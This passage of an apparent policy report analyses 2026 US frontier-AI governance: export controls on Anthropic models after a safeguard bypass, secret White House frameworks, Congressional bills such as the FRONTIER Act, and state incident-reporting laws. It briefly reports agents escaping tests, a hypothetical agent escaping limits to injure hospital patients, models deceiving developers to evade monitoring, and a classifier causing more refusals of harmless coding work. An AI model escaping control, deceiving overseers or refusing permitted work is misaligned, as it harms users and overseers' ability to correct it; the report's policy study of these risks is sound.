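Commerce eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic described the approved users as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

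In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's view seems at odds with its parent department's decision to block the model.

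Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing power for government research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Outsiders cannot tell which of these promises, if any, Commerce demanded in return for lifting the controls.

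Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak, or bypass of a model's safeguards, is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a working attack
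- how easily others could find or obtain it

Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same work. A scale like this could help officials explain why they had stopped one model but not another. But companies wrote this one, so the government would need to be confident that it didn't understate the risks.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

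OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5. Instead it began with a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reported the request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

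By mid-July, officials had begun deciding which companies could use the latest frontier models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users, who often included large customers. The executive order had described this as a joint decision by developers and the government. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for companies' AI releases.

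### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August, and the White House says it finalised its voluntary framework that day. Officials discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

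Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The suit seeks only information, so even a complete victory would leave the framework in place. A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, asked Trump to publish the framework.

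Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose code developers do not release. If so, open-weight models may fall outside it. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know exactly which models the framework covers or who has seen it. It was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a great deal to Britain's institute after it temporarily lost access in 2026.

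Keeping the benchmark itself secret is reasonable, because publishing it could help attackers and let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. Those reasons do not apply to the list of participating companies, the deadlines, or the procedure for a developer that disagrees with a decision.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a further agreement at the White House, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The standards are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump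 and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). A company that broke its word might be embarrassed, but the accord would not give a regulator grounds to fine it or delay a model.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The June letter came close to licensing, because Anthropic needed official permission before it could let any foreigner use its models. But Commerce imposed the requirement on only one company, three days after release.

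The GPT-5.6 case is less clear. The executive order did not oblige OpenAI to accept the government's request. But Commerce had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier, and a company that has just seen this happen may well treat a request as an order. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Whether this is right depends largely on what would happen to a developer that refused a request, and none of the leading American companies appears to have done so.

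There is less evidence for a permanent system than for what happened that summer. Both cases fell within a single month. Officials may have examined later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra under the August framework, but without its text, outsiders cannot tell what standard those models had to meet.

"De facto licensing" still seems a fair description of how the administration treated these two companies in June and July, though it makes that treatment sound better for developers than it was. Under an ordinary licensing system, a developer can apply under published criteria and, once it has permission, sell the product with some confidence. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not protect it from a shutdown three days after launch.

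### The arguments for and against the government's action

The best defence of the June letter is that Commerce acted within three days of the models' release, while a new statute would have taken months at least. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping review can make sense in an emergency, but it meant that fewer officials could have caught a mistake.

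The security risk was also real. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds much of the legal reasoning novel but accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. When officials hear that someone has bypassed a safeguard, they cannot immediately know how far the method goes, which is a reasonable argument for a short pause. Controls lasting 18 days are harder to justify, because Anthropic said on the first day that it had already confirmed that other public models could do what the report described.

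Commerce's legal authority was doubtful on at least two points. It cited a rule on military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered citizens of every country. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology, which fits a worldwide measure better. But both grounds apply only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had no such power.

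The government's most promising reply is that access to a model starts to resemble a transfer of technology if a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this by comparing access to a model with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code with great effort, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude object code.

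Secrecy made these problems worse. The public saw the letter only because journalists obtained it. Just Security could not tell why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link to the Department of War's designation of the company as a supply chain risk in February. A published explanation would have made that speculation much easier to assess.

The same secrecy could allow favouritism in later decisions. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other, or that holds back a company when the president's family has invested in its competitor. A developer that suspected such treatment would have trouble proving it, because there are no public criteria against which to compare the decision.

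Anthropic also had no practical way to appeal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a court to cancel the letter and arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Few courts could settle a novel question of export law that quickly, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch has a strong reason not to sue.

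Some of the harshest critics accept that the government needs this kind of power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it disclosed the decision and courts could review it. The center also suggests letting Congress overturn such a restriction.

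## Bills before the US Congress: mandatory testing, audits and orders to stop

A federal statute could give the government the power it improvised in June 2026, along with published criteria for using it and a way to challenge its use in court. By early December Congress had passed no such law, though members of both parties had put forward bills, drafts and outlines. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in the next one. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

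### From a testing centre to an emergency stop

The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, called the AI Security and Innovation Act in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the most that CAISI could receive in 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it and another amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He expected to settle the funding figure before the full House voted.

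Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, would go further. Under her October framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. The framework has no legislative text, and her staff have not decided how to enforce it.

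Senate majority leader John Thune has been negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that their draft would let the government block certain releases, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer could breach this duty without breaking any specific rule. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Cruz also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models.

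Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026).

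AI companies have written proposals too. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

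Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposal is an outline, and so is the SAFE AI Act. Three House members announced the Act on 19 November in a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

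### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of these proposals. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

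As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers and adds duties at each step.

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
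- **Large frontier developers** also have revenues above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. They must publish and follow a safety framework, register with Commerce, pay for a yearly outside audit, and report every three months on the risks of using their own models internally.
- **Very large frontier developers** have revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports on them at least every six months.

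Any loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is harmed, so the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably have qualified. Breaching these reporting duties could cost up to $1 million a day.

Because of the revenue tests, a company could spend $20 billion on AI and stay in the lowest tier if it used its models only internally and sold almost nothing. It would not have to give Commerce a framework, audit or report on internal use, even though its risks would come from internal use. Commerce also could not lower the compute threshold if training became more efficient, because the bill only lets it raise the thresholds.

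In the yearly audit, an outside firm checks whether a developer has substantially followed its own framework. The licensed verifier has the harder and more useful task of judging whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is defined by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

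This measure would be difficult to apply because a verifier would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers. A model expected to bring great medical advances could pass with a higher risk of disaster than a less useful one, and the people who bear that risk may not be the ones who benefit.

The developer has 14 days after receiving a verifier's report to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier then has a week to say whether the response is adequate. The bill sets fines for developers that fail to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to it, but no specific fine for rejecting its recommendations. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

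Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters they failed to foresee. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But with this much immunity, a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, and only if the Commerce Department discovered the carelessness.

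### Three designs for control over a release

Suppose testers find, shortly before a launch, that a model can plan an attack on a power grid. If the law provides only for testing, they can warn the developer, but the developer decides what to do. Nobody carries a burden of proof, because no legal decision depends on the result. If the testers run late, the launch goes ahead before they finish. CAISI and the British institute already work this way, with developers' consent. A statute could stop developers from refusing access and still let them decide whether to release the model.

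Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to take the finding to a judge and prove that the danger was imminent. The model could stay on sale until then, so slow testing would again favour the developer. Courts can issue temporary orders within days in urgent cases, so proving imminence is more likely to be the obstacle than court delays. A test may show that a model could help an attacker without showing that anyone is about to use it that way, and a judge could reasonably find that evidence insufficient. By the time the government had stronger evidence, it might be too late to contain an open-weight model.

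Requiring permission before release shifts the burden to the developer, which has to satisfy the regulator before it can put the model on the market, as in American drug approval. Late testing then harms the developer and deprives the public of a model that may be safe. A workable licence would also have to require something more limited than proof that a model is harmless, such as passing a set list of tests and showing that particular safeguards work.

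The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fall between the court-order and permission designs. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use without going to court first, but would have to justify the order afterwards.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
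2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The secretary decides within 30 days of that request. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes first.
4. While the provisional order is still in force, the secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
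5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30 days, the secretary has five days left to issue the final order. If the secretary misses that deadline, the restriction ends, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

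| Design | Who must prove what | If the tester or official runs late |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | Nobody; testers try to persuade the developer | The release goes ahead |
| Court order | The government must prove imminent danger to a judge | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The secretary must justify an order already in force | The order lapses |
| Permission before release | The developer must satisfy the regulator | The model stays off the market |

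A statute can make companies wait for a review while leaving the burden of proof on the government. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. A similar rule for AI would delay the release of each covered model for a short, fixed period, and the government would have to persuade a judge to extend it. That looks better suited to frontier models than any of the three pure designs, because testers would get guaranteed time before an irreversible release and officials could not keep a product off the market by doing nothing.

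The FRONTIER Act has no such waiting period. Large developers must file a registration statement before operating a frontier model, but Commerce does not have to approve the model. An emergency order would therefore depend on a verifier, CAISI or the developer having already found the danger.

### How many testers would a deadline require?

Any fixed testing period creates a staffing problem. The following figures are illustrative. If developers release 30 covered models a year and each test takes 45 days, the average number of tests running at once is

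30 × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.7.

With a team of 12 people on each test, the government would need about 45 testers. Faster release schedules increase this number in proportion.

| Covered releases a year | Tests running at once | Testers needed | Budget per tester from $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.7 | 45 | $444,000 |
| 60 | 7.4 | 89 | $225,000 |
| 120 | 14.8 | 178 | $112,000 |

The last column divides all the money in the CAISI bill among the testers, leaving none for computing power, secure facilities or CAISI's other duties. Funding would therefore be tight even in the first row. The bill's cap on technical experts might become a problem before the money did.

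These averages also assume that launches arrive evenly. If they came at random, more than four tests would need to run at once about 31 per cent of the time. Covering demand 96 per cent of the time would take seven teams, or 84 people. Real launches may bunch even more, because a company has a reason to respond quickly to a rival's new model.

With only 45 testers, the office could complete about 30 tests a year. If releases doubled to 60, the testers would have to cut each test from 45 days to about 22 or leave half the models untested. In a system that provides only for testing, the untested models would reach the public anyway. A licensing office that kept to 45 days would have about 30 models waiting by the end of the first year, and developers would press it to approve them with less scrutiny. Under the court-order design, officials would often lack the evidence to bring a case.

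How a law defines a release therefore matters as much as the budget. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report whenever a developer substantially modifies a model, for instance by publishing its weights or adding a risky new feature. A testing law with the same trigger could require far more tests than there are new models. Testers could run a full test after a large increase in capability and a short one after a smaller update, but they would then need a quick way to tell the two apart.

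### Capture and political leverage

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's outline "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that established companies will write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. That suspicion is fair for any company that drafts its own regulation. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has done so, publishing a federal blueprint on 2 June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

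The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly address this objection, because the most expensive duties fall only on companies with billions of dollars in revenue. A start-up that adapts existing models to a narrow task, without crossing the compute threshold, would have no duties under the bill. The risk of capture may be greater among the verifiers. Very few developers would fall in the top tier, so a verifier might depend on one or two customers for most of its income. The bill requires a verifier to show its independence from the AI industry before taking the work, but the developers would still choose and pay it.

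The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to check frontier developers at first, arguing that no private market for this work exists yet. It says officials should hand the job over only gradually and keep the power to step in. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on private verifiers from the outset. Its verification duty starts up to a year after the Commerce Department first licenses a verifier with room for a client, so the duty never begins if no firm qualifies.

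Another danger is that an administration might seek political leverage over a company by threatening to stop its model for reasons unrelated to safety. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will. The secretary would only have to consult the new under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary would also appoint.

The bill does include safeguards. Congress would receive every emergency order within three days, and Commerce would have to publish the final ones. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue to stop any attempt to do so. An administration might still avoid this clause by giving another reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which Commerce cited in June.

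The weakest point is the provisional order. Until the secretary issues a final order, courts may hear only constitutional claims against the provisional one. If the secretary let it lapse without issuing a final order, no court could decide whether the facts had justified a suspension of up to 45 days. That is more than twice as long as the June controls lasted, and long enough to ruin a launch. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order after a week or two. A court-order system protects developers better on this point, because officials have to convince a judge before they act.

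### Free speech and agency power

A law against publishing model weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. American courts are also especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection as source code and that an order against publishing them is a prior restraint, like an order against printing a newspaper article.

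The government's best reply is that it would be restricting what weights do. People cannot read a model's weights for ideas as programmers read source code, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. That reasoning would help the government defend a narrow order based on a model's proven ability to build weapons much more than one based on the political views in a model's output.

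Disclosure duties raise their own free-speech problem. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Developers might argue that a compulsory risk assessment also forces them to state an opinion on a disputed subject. A duty to report test results and incident dates is easier to defend, because these are closer to plain facts.

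Agencies also have less freedom to interpret their powers than before. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. These rulings are a strong reason not to base a licensing system on old export statutes, but a weaker objection to a new law, because Congress can grant the power explicitly, as the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act does.

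The bill is more vulnerable where it leaves standards to later rules. Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for verifiers, and define which changes to a model count as substantial. It would have to consult the public on each, and developers could sue over the results. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that all this work falls to an under secretary whose post rests on a single line in the definitions. The bill does avoid one recent legal problem, because the government would sue for its fines in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person facing securities fraud fines is entitled to a jury, so the agency could not impose them in its own proceedings.

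### Whether federal law should displace state law

Pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, has drawn more opposition than any testing duty. Companies want one set of rules instead of many, and Cruz has complained of a "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

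Opposition came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but would do more harm than good unless its authors fixed the pre-emption provision.

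The FRONTIER Act narrows the ban to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws to developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits, praised the change and called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the narrower ban has no expiry date, whereas the earlier one would have ended after three years. If the federal rules fell behind the technology, states could not add their own rules on those subjects until Congress acted again.

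Which laws the ban would reach is also unclear. States could not enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas, which might mean only laws passed later. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing statutes in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the ban. State attorneys general could instead sue developers under the federal law, but states would lose the right to demand more than that law does in those areas.

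Critics also dislike the federal rules that would replace the state ones. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Anyone, including employees, could report critical safety incidents through the bill's confidential channel, but the channel does not cover a company that quietly ignores its safety framework. In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

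That would give developers less uniform rules, but it would be less risky while the federal system is new. As written, the ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, while developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks and longer to hire a verifier. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

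## California, New York and Illinois: state laws on disclosure, incidents and audits

The state laws that Congress might displace are currently the main binding rules on frontier models in the United States. California's has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois's heaviest duties start a year later. All three make developers publish information and report serious incidents, but none lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous.

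### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those for any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

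Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs to include little about safety, since it covers matters such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which would probably breach the law today if the model's training exceeded the compute threshold.

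Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company sets its danger levels, which protections it applies when a model reaches one, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses its own danger levels and protections. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

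Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, which is the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, regardless of how many died.

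Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

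The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft led to an injury. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

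Those protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

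A violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. The resulting compromise dropped the deployment ban. It used much of California's text and kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute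 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version of the act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. The act has the same two tiers as SB 53 and very similar rules on frameworks and release reports. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and they must send reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This office can issue regulations, including further reporting duties. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

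Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed, and a late filer can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It copies California's tiers and definitions and has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as New York. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an outside body. Large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the act. A company may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but this requirement involves no judgement about whether the model is safe.

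| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
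| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in these states as well as across the country. The rules on frameworks are so similar that a developer can probably write one framework for all three states. Any of the three attorneys general could then sue if the developer failed to follow it.

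### One incident under three laws

Suppose in 2028 a large developer uses an AI agent to maintain its computer systems. The agent escapes its limits, gets into a hospital's network and disables a system that controls medication, seriously injuring two patients. At 9 am on Monday 6 March, the developer's engineers read logs that clearly show what happened. All three states require a report because this is a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

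1. **Tuesday, 9 am.** If the agent is still in the network and patients are in imminent danger, the developer must have told a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency by now. All three laws have this 24-hour rule.
2. **Thursday, 9 am.** The developer must have reported to New York's new office, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
3. **21 March.** The developer's 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services run out.

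The developer could not easily postpone the Thursday deadline by continuing to investigate. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about the start date.

Incident reports can be very short. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On California's form, developers also state whether the incident involved internal use. Neither statute requires the developer to hand over its logs or explain the cause, although New York's office could issue regulations requiring more information after an incident.

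The public might learn nothing from the reports for months. California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes the same exemption in New York. Each state will publish a yearly summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The summaries covering this incident would be due in January 2029, about ten months later. Officials can share reports with other parts of government before then, but the California and Illinois acts do not require the developer to tell the hospital or the patients.

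If the developer did not report the incident, officials might still hear of it from an employee or the hospital. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The three attorneys general could then each seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the combined $3 million is about 80 minutes of sales. Lying about the incident or breaking its own framework would be separate violations that could add to the total. The fines alone look too small to deter a large company from hiding something that could ruin a product launch, and the risk of being caught in a cover-up is probably a stronger deterrent.

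If the agent had entered the network without hurting anyone, the loss-of-control category would not apply. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues (2026), who identify the lack of a duty to report near misses as a gap in SB 53. Gomez and colleagues also found that the law has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, or to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

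Near misses are often the best warning available. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British AI Security Institute published an account in July 2026 that recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions across ten evaluation runs. A developer with a similar record in its internal work might have nothing to report to California, New York or Illinois, as long as nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive the developer.

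### How the Illinois audit works

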